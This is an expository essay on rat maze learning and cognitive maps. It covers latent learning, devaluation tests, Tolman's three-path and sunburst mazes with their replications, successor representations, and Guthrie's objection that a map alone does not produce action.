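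Philip Jensen gives the most serious alternative to the map explanation that doesn't rely on hidden reward. On his account, a rat confined in a blind alley gets tired of the alley's sights and smells and starts to avoid them, so exploration reduces its errors even if it doesn't learn the layout. He tested this with three kinds of exploration. Rats that spent six hours over two days exploring a maze with blind alleys later ran it better than controls. Rats that explored only the true path, with the entrances to the alleys blocked, gained no advantage when he opened them. Rats that explored an open network of hexagons without dead ends also gained no advantage, although a map might have shown them a short way to the food once they had found it.

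The result from the open network is harder for Tolman to explain. But the network offered many good routes, so a rat without a map may not have done much worse than a rat with one. Jensen's result suggests that avoiding dead ends accounts for some of the improvement in mazes like Blodgett's. It has little bearing on Seward's T, where both boxes were familiar and the rat had to pick the one that now held food.

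### The record in 1951 and in textbooks since

In 1951 Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the field and sorted its experiments into four designs. Philip Jensen counted 76 references in the review and at least thirty further studies by 1957. Croake used the same classification in 1973. His lists of results come out as follows:

| Design | Found latent learning | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to an empty end box, then food | 6 | 2 |
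| Free exploration or similar experience, then a change in what an end box offers | 9 | 2 |
| Training with food or water that the rat does not want, then hunger or thirst | 6 | 2 |
| Training while hungry or thirsty, then a switch to the other need | 6 | 11 |

The count is only a rough guide. Croake lists an experiment by Karn and Porter as positive although its result was not statistically significant. He also explains away many of the failures, citing reasons such as dry food, end boxes that looked too alike or a sample of only 12 rats, but seldom examines the successes as closely. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes a study in which the kind of experience rats had before any reward affected how fast they learned once it arrived. Latent learning may also be limited to certain animals, since James and Woodruff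 found no sign of it in 65 earthworms.

The many failures in the last row are informative. Spence and Lippitt also trained rats that were thirsty throughout, with water on one side of the maze and food on the other. Nearly all of them learned to go to the water, and they kept going there when the experimenters made them hungry instead. Cached values would produce this behaviour, because making the rat hungry doesn't change them. If the water is worth 1 and the other assumptions are the same as above, 14 visits bring the value of the water side to 0.96, against 0.19 for the food side.

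Edward Walker got around this problem by training thirsty rats until 95 per cent of their choices were for the water side, then removing the water and running them for seven more days, until they chose the two sides equally often. When he made them hungry, they went to the food significantly more often than chance. Perhaps they had known where the food was from the start, and a strong habit of choosing the water side had hidden that knowledge. But they also visited the food side much more during those seven days, so they may have learned the food's location then. Croake thinks that a very thirsty rat may be too distracted by its thirst to notice food, in which case its map contains mainly what the rat needed while making it.

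Textbooks tend to give a simpler account. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. He found several persistent errors, including the claims that the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that a cognitive map is the only explanation. He also objects to describing Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought reinforcement necessary for learning. Croake describes Skinner in much this way. In *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, Abramson (2013) similarly complains that textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourist positions and leave out the later theorists who revised them.

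Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats were reinforced with food from day 11 onwards, so any reinforcement theory would predict that they would improve after that. Lumen Learning overlooks this when it still teaches that, if reinforcement were necessary, these rats should have been as slow as the rats that never found food. The speed of their improvement was harder to explain, but Hull's revised theory offered an explanation. Robert Jensen is right that the experiments did not refute reinforcement theory in general, though they did make it hard to maintain that a meal affects only the turns that came before it.

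### Spoiling the food

The dispute over hidden rewards is hard to settle because an experimenter can never be sure that a run gave the rat no reward. Outcome devaluation, a revaluation test that makes the outcome less attractive, avoids this problem because the experimenter openly rewards the action during training.

The standard example is Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which rats came to dislike the food they had pressed a lever for. One group received sucrose pellets paired with injections of a toxin that made them ill. A control group received the pellets and the injections at separate times, so that any general effect of the illness would be the same in both groups. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so no rat could learn to stop pressing by getting a pellet it disliked. The first group still pressed less than the controls.

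If the rats had relied on cached values, the two groups should have pressed equally, since the formula doesn't change Q(press) until the rat presses again. The result is better evidence than the Y-maze that rats know what their actions lead to, because even if reward was present throughout, a theorist still has to explain why its later loss of value affects how much the rats press.

However, a rat can know what an action leads to without simulating it. A simulation goes through the steps in between, as Kelvin's tide predictor goes through all the heights between now and the next high water. A rat could pass Adams and Dickinson's test with only a stored link from lever to pellet and a present distaste for pellets. It need not represent itself pressing the lever, walking to the food tray, eating and falling ill. Two stored facts are also enough for the Y-maze. Experiments that block a familiar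 route are more demanding, because the rat may have to combine several things it knows.

Even knowledge of outcomes may stop guiding behaviour. In a 1982 follow-up, Adams found that rats that had pressed the lever many more times kept pressing after the pellets had lost their appeal. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* calls this a seminal finding for separating habits from goal-directed behaviour and says it has been replicated frequently in animals and people. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports a related effect with hunger. Rats trained while hungry pressed less when they were no longer hungry, but only if they had eaten the pellets in that state before the test. The size of the reduction depended on the amount of training.

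Other results cast doubt on whether long training reliably has this effect. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found that extensively trained animals still responded less for a reinforcer that had been devalued. In the more recent *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions, and letting them drink alcohol just before the test still reduced their pressing. The reduction was larger than in an earlier test after 50 sessions for some rats and smaller for others. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally in people.

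A subject that keeps responding may also still want the outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that when an experimenter has not devalued the outcome enough, actions still aimed at it look like habits. An overtrained rat that keeps pressing may therefore have stopped using what it knows about the lever, or it may know what the lever brings and still find the pellets acceptable.

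## Detours and shortcuts: using the map when a route is blocked

A rat can pass a revaluation test if it knows what its action leads to. A blocked route is a harder problem because the same obstacle may close other routes too. To avoid a wasted trip, the rat has to work out which ones. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik described a maze that poses this problem. It led to the classic detour test, in which experimenters block a known route and see whether the animal picks the right alternative without fresh trial and error.

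### The three-path maze

Three paths ran from a junction near the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest. Path 2 rejoined path 1 before the food, so those two shared their last stretch, while path 3 shared no part with either.

Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, describe the protocol, which they repeated with simulated rats. Training took 12 runs a day for 14 days. On the first day the rats went down each path once and then ran freely, and they came to prefer path 1. From the second day, on most runs, a block closed path 1 before the point where path 2 joined it. A rat that met this block went back to the junction and usually took path 2, the shorter of the two open routes. On day 15 the block moved to the stretch that paths 1 and 2 share. The rat ran up path 1, found it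 closed and came back to the junction. Path 2, which had been the right choice there for two weeks, now led to the same block.

According to *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien* (Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock, 2010), the real rats came back to the junction and preferred path 3. Tolman called this insight. The rats had learned that paths 1 and 2 both end in the shared stretch, so they could apply what they found at the end of path 1 to path 2.

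In 1991, F. Ciancia re-examined the original report and found that later diagrams of the maze, including Tolman's own, were incomplete or wrong, and that accounts were careless about figures such as the number of runs. Ciancia also found flaws in the method that left room for doubt. But Bouchekioua and colleagues point out that Dove and Thompson had repeated the experiment in 1943 without the worst of these flaws and got the same result.

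Dove and Thompson also had a simpler explanation. During training, rats had bumped into the gate at the far end of path 2. Both ends of path 2 meet path 1 at a right angle, so a rat on its way back from the block might mistake the entrance for the exit it had learned to dislike, and go on to path 3. Caldwell and Jones tested this in 1954 in a maze where the two ends looked very different, and their rats still made the detour.

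Tolman admitted in 1933 that another of his mazes had given the opposite result to the one his theory predicted. Rats learned to go through a white curtain to reach food and to avoid a black curtain, which led to a dead end and a shock. The experimenter then put them straight into the food compartment and shocked them there. Back at the start, they ran through the white curtain as before. They gave up only after being shocked on arrival, and by the third run none would leave the start. These rats failed a revaluation test much like the one that Tolman and Gleitman's rats later passed. One difference is that Tolman and Gleitman's rats could go to a second box with food, whereas these rats had only a shock behind the other curtain.

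### A stored table that goes out of date

An agent can pass revaluation tests without any lookahead if it stores a table of which places tend to follow which under its current habits. Peter Dayan proposed such a table in 1993 and called it the successor representation.

Let *T* be a grid of probabilities in which the entry for places *s* and *s′* gives the chance that the agent's next step from *s* takes it to *s′*. Let γ be a discount, here 0.9, so that a visit counts for nine tenths as much with each step it lies in the future. The table is

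M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

The term I counts the place where the agent is now, γT the place it will reach next, γ²T² the one after that, and so on. Each entry of M is therefore a discounted count of future visits to one place from another. If *r* lists the reward at each place, the values of all the places are

V = M r

Suppose the entrances to the three paths lie 3, 5 and 8 steps from the food, the food is worth 1, and a run ends when the rat reaches it. A rat that enters path 1 always reaches the food three steps later, so the table's entry for that pair is 0.9³, or 0.729. The entries for the other two paths are 0.9⁵ and 0.9⁸. Now the block appears on the shared stretch, and the rat meets it at the end of path 1. The values in the last two columns rest on the generous assumption that this one visit fully corrects the value of path 1.

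| | Steps to food | Value before the block | Stored table after the block | Lookahead on the corrected map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Path 2 | 5 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0 |
| Path 3 | 8 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.430 |

The agent learns its table from the steps it takes, so the trip up path 1 corrects only the entries for places on path 1. The entry for the entrance to path 2 still puts the food five steps away, and an agent that relies on it will walk into the block again. An agent with cached values makes the same mistake. An agent with lookahead removes one link from its map, finds that neither path 1 nor path 2 now reaches the food, and takes path 3.

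A change in reward is much easier to handle with the stored table, because *r* is separate from M. If the food becomes as unpleasant as it was pleasant, its entry in *r* goes from 1 to −1 and all three values change sign before the rat takes a step. An agent with such a table would also choose correctly at Tolman and Gleitman's fork.

An agent could also correct *T* and recompute the whole table, which would give path 2 its proper value of zero. But it would need to have kept *T*, a map of single steps, and to use it to work out where every route now leads, which is lookahead for all places at once.

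The three-path maze is an imperfect test, though, because a rat using the stored table can pass it if the block is unpleasant enough. Suppose the block stands just beyond the point where path 2 joins path 1, one step from the entrance to path 1 and three from the entrance to path 2. If the rat now gives that point a value of −0.5, the value of path 1 falls by 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.279, and the value of path 2 falls by 0.5 × 0.9³ to 0.226. The rat then chooses path 3, which has the highest value at 0.430, even though the table still shows all three routes as open.

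Bouchekioua and colleagues propose much the same thing in terms of conditioning. In sensory preconditioning, an animal first learns that one signal, such as a light, predicts another, such as a tone. A shock later follows the tone, and afterwards the light alone frightens the animal, although no shock has ever followed it. They suggest that the rat likewise learns that path 2 predicts the shared stretch, then that the shared stretch predicts the block, and so avoids path 2 as a conditioned response. They think this casts doubt on the cognitive map, but it seems to do so only if a map must be more than a set of learned links that an animal can combine when it chooses. On their account, the rat need not know that path 2 is *closed*, only expect it to lead somewhere it dislikes. A maze with another route that passed the same point but still reached the food could test this. A rat with an accurate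 map would use that route, whereas one that disliked the point would avoid it.

In simulations by Martinet and colleagues, rats solved the maze by lookahead with a map that contained little information. Their model of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, stores mainly which places connect to which. To plan, it sends a signal backwards from the food, from place to place. The signal weakens at each link, an effect much like that of the factor of 0.9 above. A block cuts a link, so the signal reaches the junction only by way of path 3. Forty simulated rats chose path 3 significantly more often than path 2. In a maze four times the size, the signal could fade into the background noise before it reached the junction, and the simulated rats chose between paths 2 and 3 more or less at random unless the model had an extra layer that treated a whole corridor as a single place.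 These results aren't evidence about real rats, but they are a reminder that a rat with a perfectly good map may fail a detour test because the food is too many links away.

### Strip maps, comprehensive maps and the sunburst maze

In 1948, Tolman distinguished narrow strip maps from broad comprehensive maps. A strip map connects the animal's position to the goal by a single path. A comprehensive map covers a wider area, so the animal can still do fairly well when it starts from somewhere new or its usual route changes. Without such a change, animals with either kind of map behave the same way.

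A rat in the three-path maze needs more than a strip map, but it only has to know how familiar corridors connect. To head for the food across ground it has never crossed, it would also need some record of directions and distances. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tried to find out whether rats have such a record. They even defined expecting food at a place as taking the path that points there when the trained path is closed.

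They trained 56 female rats to run across a round table, three feet wide, and into an alley on the far side. From there a raised path turned left, then right, then right again, and ended in a straight five-foot stretch to the food. The only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp six inches behind the food box, pointing down this last stretch. After four days each rat had made five full runs.

On the fifth day, the rats found the alley closed and the rest of the old route gone. Twelve new six-foot paths fanned out from the table at intervals of 10 degrees, starting at a right angle to the alley on the food's side. Six shorter paths fanned out on the other side, where the room was too small for full-length ones. The experimenters counted a path as chosen when a rat ran to the end of it. Three rats made no choice in six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36 per cent) took path 6, which ended four inches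 from where the entrance to the food box had been. An even spread over the twelve paths would have put about 8 per cent on each. Another 17 per cent took path 1, at the edge of the fan, and only 9 per cent took the two paths nearest the one they had trained on.

Tolman and colleagues anticipated the objection that the rats had merely run towards the lamp, as they had been rewarded for doing in training. They replied that rats need a landmark to judge where they are, and that the lamp served as one. They argued that it could not have been a simple signal to approach, because the rats had run at it head-on along the last straight in training, whereas on path 6 its light came from 50 degrees to one side. If a roughly similar view of the lamp was enough to attract rats, the neighbouring paths should have drawn them too, but only five rats took path 5 or path 7. Path 5 is the more informative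 of the two. The light there came from 40 degrees, closer to head-on than on path 6, so rats trying to recover the old view of the lamp had a reason to prefer it. However, the rats had plenty of time to look around. They took three and a half minutes on average, and every one tried the first foot or so of several paths before choosing one. Tolman and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which was to move the lamp away from the food.

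### Eighty years of replications

Other laboratories did move the lamp. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected every published experiment they could find that used a sunburst maze or one very like it. They found 47 experiments in 13 studies, including the original, on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. They left out untrained animals and animals with brain damage, and wherever possible used only each subject's first choice. For each experiment, they compared the choices with a thousand random simulations and recorded which kind of path the subjects chose most, provided they chose it more often than expected by chance.

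| Path that subjects preferred | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the trained path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| Some unremarkable path | 13% |
| At the edge of the fan | 6% |
| One that a light or similar cue picked out | 6% |

These are shares of experiments, so a group of four rats counts as much as a group of fifty, and 17 per cent is not the chance that a given rat will take a shortcut. The figure is probably too high, because Duvelle and Grieves counted ties between the shortcut and another path as successes, and failures are less likely to be published. None of the six studies from the first twenty years reproduced Tolman's result. The first clear success came from four blind rats. Another researcher, Harley, found a preference for the shortcut in one experiment but not in the next, and in that maze the shortcut was also next to the trained path.

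The lamp is a poor explanation for rats' choice of path. Two teams, Gentry and colleagues and Birch and Korn, closely copied Tolman's apparatus and training and put lamps in various positions. Their rats favoured neither the paths that led towards a lamp nor the shortcut. Gentry's team then built a fully circular version, with the food and a lamp on one side of the table and the trained path leaving from the other. Most of the rats chose paths next to the trained one, which led directly away from the food and the lamp.

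Duvelle and Grieves think it more likely that the rats chose a neighbouring path because they had learned to head in a certain direction from the table and took the nearest path available, which requires no knowledge of where the food is. If the rats had instead been trying to get back onto the old route beyond the block, they should have preferred whichever neighbouring path was more likely to cross it, and Duvelle and Grieves found no sign of this across the experiments. The maze itself may also have made these paths attractive, since even untrained rats tended to favour them as long as the original path was still in place.

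Rats often showed no preference, which points to a difficulty with the whole design. A shortcut is evidence of a map only if it is new to the animal, but rats in a strange place tend to explore or become frightened. In one of Birch and Korn's experiments, 53 per cent of the rats never made a choice.

Nobody knows why Tolman's own rats did so well. They came from strains bred for good or bad maze performance, but the "bright" and "dull" rats took the shortcut about equally often. They had just finished 18 days in another maze, so they may have been calmer than most. Eight of them first ran down one of the short paths, and the published figures use their second choices. Something in the room may also have guided them. Ritchie, one of the three authors, found soon afterwards that rats in another maze were using the position of their home cages to find their way, and he described the change after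 he removed the cages as "astounding". The 1946 report does not mention where the cages stood.

Ritchie also tried a version in which the rats started the test from the opposite side of the room. Of the 42 that chose a path, 24 took the one at the edge of the fan on the side where the food had been. Tolman thought the rats' map was right about the side of the room but wrong about the exact spot. But an illuminated wall seems to have guided the rats, because they had no preference in a preliminary test without it. Tolman himself thought that too few landmarks and too much repetition produce strip maps, so by his own account a dark room with one small lamp was poorly suited to testing for a comprehensive map.

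Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the sunburst maze is a "poor standalone demonstration of map-based navigation", but that the general case for cognitive maps rests on other evidence and still holds. Both points seem right. Yet textbooks and lectures still present the experiment as a classic, and most readers never hear of the failed replications. Half of the twelve replications have fewer than ten citations each.

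### People in the same maze

Wilson and Wilson, and later Doner and colleagues, put people in virtual versions of the maze with a light above the goal. Unlike rats, people followed the light. When the experimenters moved it, fewer people took the true shortcut, and many went towards the light even when this took them away from the goal.

Wilson and Wilson then asked their participants to point to the goal from the choice point. The group that had taken the shortcut most often did no better than the other groups. People could also draw a reasonable plan of the maze whether or not they had found the shortcut. Duvelle and Grieves take this as evidence that people do not solve the task with a cognitive map, since the successful ones should have had better maps. It seems at least as plausible that most participants had a usable map and did not consult it. If so, the sunburst maze can fail to detect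 a map even in people who can draw one on request, and the failures with rats are weaker evidence against maps than they look.

A study of rats by Muir and Taube fits this reading. They recorded from head-direction cells, neurons that fire when the animal faces a particular way. In 16 tests, the four rats chose the shortcut first only once. The cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test, so the rats were not disoriented. Muir and Taube did not record the hippocampal place cells that many researchers regard as the map itself.

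### Running totals, remembered corners and wild bats

An animal can also head straight for an unseen place without a map of the surroundings. In path integration, it keeps a running total of its own movements, which gives the direction and distance of the place it wants. Tolman and colleagues give the measurements needed to calculate this total for their maze. From the centre of the table, a rat in training ran 36 inches forward, 18 to the left, 18 forward and 60 to the right. The total is 54 inches forward and 42 to the right, a heading of about 38 degrees to the right of the alley, close to Path 6 at 40 degrees.

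A rat could therefore have found path 6 in the dark, and it may matter that the first group of rats to repeat the result was blind. But errors build up in a running total, so path integration should also spread the rats' choices to the paths on either side. Duvelle and Grieves note that Tolman's rats chose those paths less often than chance, which is equally hard to explain by path integration or by an approach to the lamp.

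Remembering particular places can also make an animal look as if it is using a map. In 2021, Philip Shamash and colleagues reported how mice fled to a shelter behind a barrier. At first the mice ran at the barrier and found their way round it by touch or sight. Within about twenty minutes they were running directly to its edge and from there to the shelter, as if they had planned the route. When the experimenters removed the barrier, the mice still ran to where the edge had been, although a mouse using an up-to-date map would have run straight to the shelter. During earlier runs of their own, they had memorised the edge as a subgoal, a place to pass on the way.

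Claims of new shortcuts in other species have often had similar problems. James Gould reported that honeybees flew directly between two feeding sites by a route they had never taken. Later teams could repeat this only when bees at one site could see prominent landmarks at the other. Most similar reports about dogs and chimpanzees allow a simpler explanation. In 1996, Simon Benhamou tested rats in conditions that should have been ideal for using a map and found no evidence that they had one.

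The best evidence comes from Egyptian fruit bats. Sivan Toledo and colleagues tracked 172 wild bats in Israel over four years and reported in 2020 that they rarely searched at random. They flew long, straight routes to particular fruit trees and often took shortcuts between them. Researchers usually can't tell whether a wild animal has flown a route before, so Lee Harten and colleagues tracked young bats from their first flights outdoors. These bats also took shortcuts they had never flown before.

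Path integration could still account for some of those flights, but not for the results Asaf Tsoar and colleagues reported in 2011. They carried bats far outside their usual range and released them. The bats flew back to their cave or to a familiar tree, even though they had made the outward journey in a box and so had no movements of their own to add up. Those released at the bottom of a deep crater were disoriented at first, while those released on its rim set off in the right direction, which suggests that they were using distant landmarks. It would be rash to extend the conclusion to laboratory rats, because bats that travel many kilometres a night over open country have much more use for a comprehensive map.

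### Which test rules out which mechanism

The mechanisms make different predictions, and no single test separates all of them.

| | Revaluation test | Three-path maze | New shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | fails | takes path 2 | fails |
| Successor representation | passes | takes path 2, unless the block itself repels | fails |
| Lookahead, known routes only | passes | takes path 3 | fails |
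| Lookahead, with directions and distances | passes | takes path 3 | passes |
| Path integration | no prediction | no prediction | passes, with some scatter |

An animal that passes a revaluation test relies on more than cached values, but it may have only a stored table. The three-path maze is evidence against the stored table too, unless the rat simply dislikes the place where it met the block. Taking a new shortcut requires knowledge of directions, which path integration can supply as well as a map can. To rule out path integration, the experimenter has to carry the animal to an unfamiliar starting point, as Tsoar's team did.

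Of these tests, the three-path maze is the most interesting for inner trial, though its result is less famous than the sunburst maze's. The rat would take path 2 out of habit, but avoids it because of where it would lead. The rat may do this without considering path 2, although its behavior looks very much like rejecting a bad option before performing it. In the model of Martinet and colleagues, the signal from the food never arrives by way of path 2, so the simulated rat takes path 3 without having considered path 2.

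## Guthrie's objection that the map leaves the rat buried in thought

Edwin Guthrie, a stimulus-response psychologist at the University of Washington, objected in *The Psychology of Learning* (1935) that signs lead Tolman's rat to judgments and hypotheses but not to action. A rat in the three-path maze could work out that the block closes path 2 as well as path 1 and still stay at the junction, because nothing in a map makes an animal move. Guthrie wrote that "so far as the theory is concerned the rat is left buried in thought", and that if the rat does reach the food box, the theory does not explain why.

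George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram quote this passage in *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They sided with Tolman against the stimulus-response school but thought that nobody had adequately answered Guthrie. Cognitive theorists found it obvious that a hungry rat that knows where the food is will go there and eat. Tolman himself connected knowledge and action whenever he inferred what a rat knew from its behaviour, but this doesn't explain how the rat's knowledge leads it to act.

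Miller and his co-authors found the same assumption in Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees. Köhler took it for granted that an ape that grasped the whole layout of a problem would behave appropriately. They once heard the psychologist Karl Lashley answer him with a story about the dedication of a steel bridge in Alaska. Nine miles of road had been blasted out of the cliffs to reach the bridge, but on the far side Lashley found only dense undergrowth and a couple of bear trails.

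The objection also casts doubt on Tolman's evidence. If his theory doesn't predict what a rat will do, nothing a rat does can count for or against it. Lambert (1956), in *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning*, reports that some investigators doubted whether the latent-learning results followed from the theory, and so whether those results tested it. Similarly, finding a map in a brain, or information in an artificial network, doesn't by itself show that it affects behaviour.

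### Rats that pulled strings

Guthrie and Tolman argued the matter over rats that had learned to pull in a pan of food by a string. The experimenter let a hungry rat eat from the pan and slowly drew it away, so the rat clutched it and pulled it back. Later the experimenter drew the pan out of reach while the rat still scrabbled for it, and sometimes the rat caught the string. Eventually the rat could pull the pan in from 50 centimetres.

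Tolman thought conditioning could not explain this. As he understood conditioning, the string should have made the rat do something like eating, its original response to food, but pulling is not like eating. Guthrie, in *Tolman on Associative Learning* (1937), answered that the rat arrived with at least five useful responses, such as pulling back a pan that moved under its foot and seizing a string that jiggled. These got it to pull while it was hungry and facing the string. Afterwards it pulled in the same circumstances without being induced to. The general rule, quoted in Appalachian State University's *Guthrie's Learning Principle*, is that when a combination of stimuli that once accompanied a movement recurs, the movement tends to follow.

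On this account, food preserves the pulling but does not strengthen it. A rat that has eaten its fill is no longer hungry, so it cannot replace the old association with a new one by doing something else while hungry in front of the string.

Guthrie accepted that things become signs of other things, but he complained that Tolman needed a further principle to get from the sign to a movement. By 1937 Tolman had supplied one. He proposed that a motivated animal tends to treat the nearer object in whatever way gets the animal to the more distant object, or keeps the animal away from it. So it was no longer quite fair to accuse Tolman of predicting nothing. But his principle assumes that the animal can already tell which way of treating the nearer object will have that result.

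Guthrie's own rule predicts the rat's movement directly, but sometimes wrongly. Applied in the simplest way, it predicts that the rats in the three-path maze would keep to path 2, their usual response to a block, but they switched to path 3.

Guthrie's better argument came from what he called his wrong acts. He had often noticed himself reacting to a signal in a highly inappropriate way, and he found no place for this in Tolman's list of kinds of learning, which seemed to him to fit only "very nice and very wise people". An expectation can explain a mistake caused by a false belief, such as a rat running to a box that no longer holds food. It explains less well why a driver who knows that the office has moved still turns towards the old one.

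In his reply, Tolman granted that animals learn many stupid things and that this was extremely important. He saw a range from "dumb" conditioning to wise expectation, and thought it would be easier to treat conditioning as a lower form of expectation than the reverse. Watching the rats had led him to believe that they first pulled the string in because they had just acquired the expectation. He also doubted that Guthrie could explain latent learning, since the rats had not made the correct response appreciably more often than the wrong one. That is a fair challenge to Guthrie, but it doesn't explain how an animal can have the correct expectation and still act wrongly.

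### Defining an expectation by what the rat does

In the 1946 paper on the sunburst maze, Tolman and colleagues tried to close the gap with a definition. They began with one that they thought earlier statements of the theory had implied:

*Definition I.* If a rat is short of food, has had training on path P and is now on path P, then it expects food at place L if and only if it runs down path P.

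They rejected this because their opponents already believed that a hungry rat tends to run down the path on which it has trained. If expecting food meant no more than that, the two theories would differ only in vocabulary. So they replaced it:

*Definition II.* If a rat that is short of food and has been trained on path P is now on P and finds it blocked, and one of the other paths leading away points directly to L, then the rat expects food at L if and only if it runs down that path.

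Definition II does separate the theories. It also leaves no gap between expectation and action for Guthrie to object to, since a rat that expects food at L and meets these conditions runs towards L by definition. For the same reason, the definition explains rather little. Saying that a rat took the shortcut because it expected food there now means only that it was the kind of rat that takes such shortcuts.

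Definition II also ties knowledge to one behaviour in one situation. Most of the rats in the experiment did not choose the shortcut, so by this definition they did not expect food at L, although all of them had run to it in training. Tolman and colleagues accepted this and supposed that these rats had not yet learned the location. But a rat that knew the location and preferred to explore would also count as not expecting food there. So would most of the rats that failed to take the shortcut in later sunburst experiments. If the rat is full or its usual path is open, the definition does not determine whether it expects food there.

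The paper's own discussion fits awkwardly with Definition II. Someone who reads and believes a sign that there is bread in the kitchen expects bread there, even if they are not hungry and do nothing about it. If they are hungry, what they do depends on where they are. Tolman and colleagues concluded that expectation could not be explicitly defined by a single response. They could say that Definition II avoids this problem because it is conditional and identifies the path by its relation to the food, not by the movements needed to run down it. That is a reasonable defence as far as movements go, but the person who knows about the bread could also tell a friend or shut the kitchen door to keep the dog out. Definition II covers only one use of what the rat knows.

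### Multiplying an expectation by a value

Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, who had offered a reinforcement explanation of Blodgett's results, also tried to make Tolman's theory workable. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, quotes their suggestion that Tolman used metaphors such as maps "to bridge over some very serious axiomatic gaps".

In their 1954 chapter on Tolman in *Modern Learning Theory*, an expectancy has three parts: a situation, a response and an outcome. At the fork of the Y-maze, for example, a rat may expect that turning left will bring food. One of their postulates turns this into behaviour. In simplified form, it is

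tendency to respond = strength of expectancy × value of outcome

where the value depends on the animal's present need and on how attractive the outcome has become to it. For a rat that also expects water on the right, this gives the same choices as lookahead, left when hungry and right when thirsty. If the food becomes unpleasant, its value turns negative and so does the tendency to turn left.

This answers Guthrie's objection for a rat at a familiar fork. The formula closely resembles Hull's product of habit, drive and incentive, but each response has its own outcome, so a change in need can lead the rat to choose one of two equally practised turns.

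A theorist must measure the value term separately from the behavior it is used to predict, as a case from Lambert shows. Several rats eat the food in front of them, and another does not. To explain the difference, a theorist adds a variable called demand and predicts that a rat in front of food will eat if and only if it demands eating. If the only way to discover the demand is to see whether the rat eats, no result could contradict the prediction. The theorist needs another measure of demand, such as the number of hours since the last meal.

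A further difficulty is that MacCorquodale and Meehl put the response into the expectancy itself. A rat that already has the expectancy "turn left, get food" only has to want food, whereas a rat with a map first has to work out which response leads to food from where it stands. They included a postulate for inference, which lets a rat combine two expectancies into a third. That accounts for the experiment by Tolman and Gleitman, but combining two expectancies is much simpler than finding a new route across a map.

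### Tolman's later theories and the sowbug

New World Encyclopedia's *Edward C. Tolman* describes two of Tolman's papers, from 1938 and 1955, as answers to the charge that he left the rat buried in thought, though it attributes the charge to Hull. The 1938 paper concerned how an animal's needs, expectations and other internal states combine to produce a choice. In the 1955 paper, the tendency to press a lever for food depended on the need for food, the value of the expected food and the expectation that pressing would bring it, with a similar term for effort subtracted. Apart from the effort term, this is close to MacCorquodale and Meehl's formula.

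Between these papers, in 1939, Tolman described an imaginary woodlouse called the schematic sowbug. It has sensors across its front end and tends to turn towards a stimulus, more strongly when its need is greater. What it expects to find at the stimulus affects how strongly it moves forward. If two stimuli attract it in different directions, it may turn from one to the other before it goes anywhere. Yoichiro Endo and Ronald Arkin turned the design into a working robot controller in 2001, so Tolman's account of how to get a body moving was at least definite enough to build from. However, the sowbug can only approach or avoid things that it senses. If a block stood between it and its food, it could not work out that it should go back and take another path.

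In the sketch that Ritchie reprints, Tolman restates his theory in new terms. An animal's "belief-value matrix" consists of its values and its general beliefs about what leads to what. The matrix governs the animal's "behavior-space", which is the situation as it appears to the animal at that moment. This space includes the animal's own behaving self, which Tolman thought his 1932 book had wrongly left out. Craik had similarly given his organism a model of its own possible actions. But Tolman also largely conceded Guthrie's objection, admitting that his theories had seldom allowed anyone to make precise deductions and test them, and suggesting that they had been "fertile primarily because loose".

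Delmore reads Tolman in a way that avoids the objection. He argues that the cognitive map was a metaphor for the causes of the rat's behaviour, and sometimes an actual diagram of them, but never a representation inside the rat. Such a diagram would include needs and forces along with routes, so there would be no gap between the map and action. But the rat would then have no map on which to try out actions. Tolman hardly mentioned maps again after his famous 1948 paper on them, which supports Delmore's reading. In that paper, however, he wrote that "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore replies that "field map" was a term for a kind of diagram psychologists used, which makes it hard to see why Tolman would place one in the rat's brain.

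### Plans for acting

Miller, Galanter and Pribram thought that an organism needs a plan as well as a map. The psychologist Lois Bloom summarises their view as saying that what we do depends on what we know and on how we use it in a plan for acting. In *Images and Plans*, someone brushing their teeth decides to answer a pile of letters after lunch. The name of the activity is enough, without a list of names or drafts of the replies. They fill in the details, down to finding a stamp, when the time comes.

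The basic unit of such a plan is a loop of testing and acting. To hammer in a nail, a person checks whether it sticks up, hits it if it does, checks again and stops when it is flush. One loop can contain others, such as lifting and lowering the hammer, so a single intention can control a long series of movements. Neither Tolman's formula nor MacCorquodale and Meehl's provides this. But the loop starts after the person has decided to hammer the nail, so it doesn't explain why they chose that over answering letters.

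### What a decision rule leaves open

A modern decision rule deals with the choice. For each available action, the agent uses its model to find the probability of each outcome, multiplies this by the outcome's value and adds up the results:

predicted value of action *a* = Σ P(outcome given *a*) × value(outcome)

It then performs the action with the highest total. In the three-path maze, a rat that applied this rule to the corrected map would take path 3. Guthrie was right that the map alone would not have been enough to predict what the rat will do, but a theory that adds a set of values and this rule does predict it.

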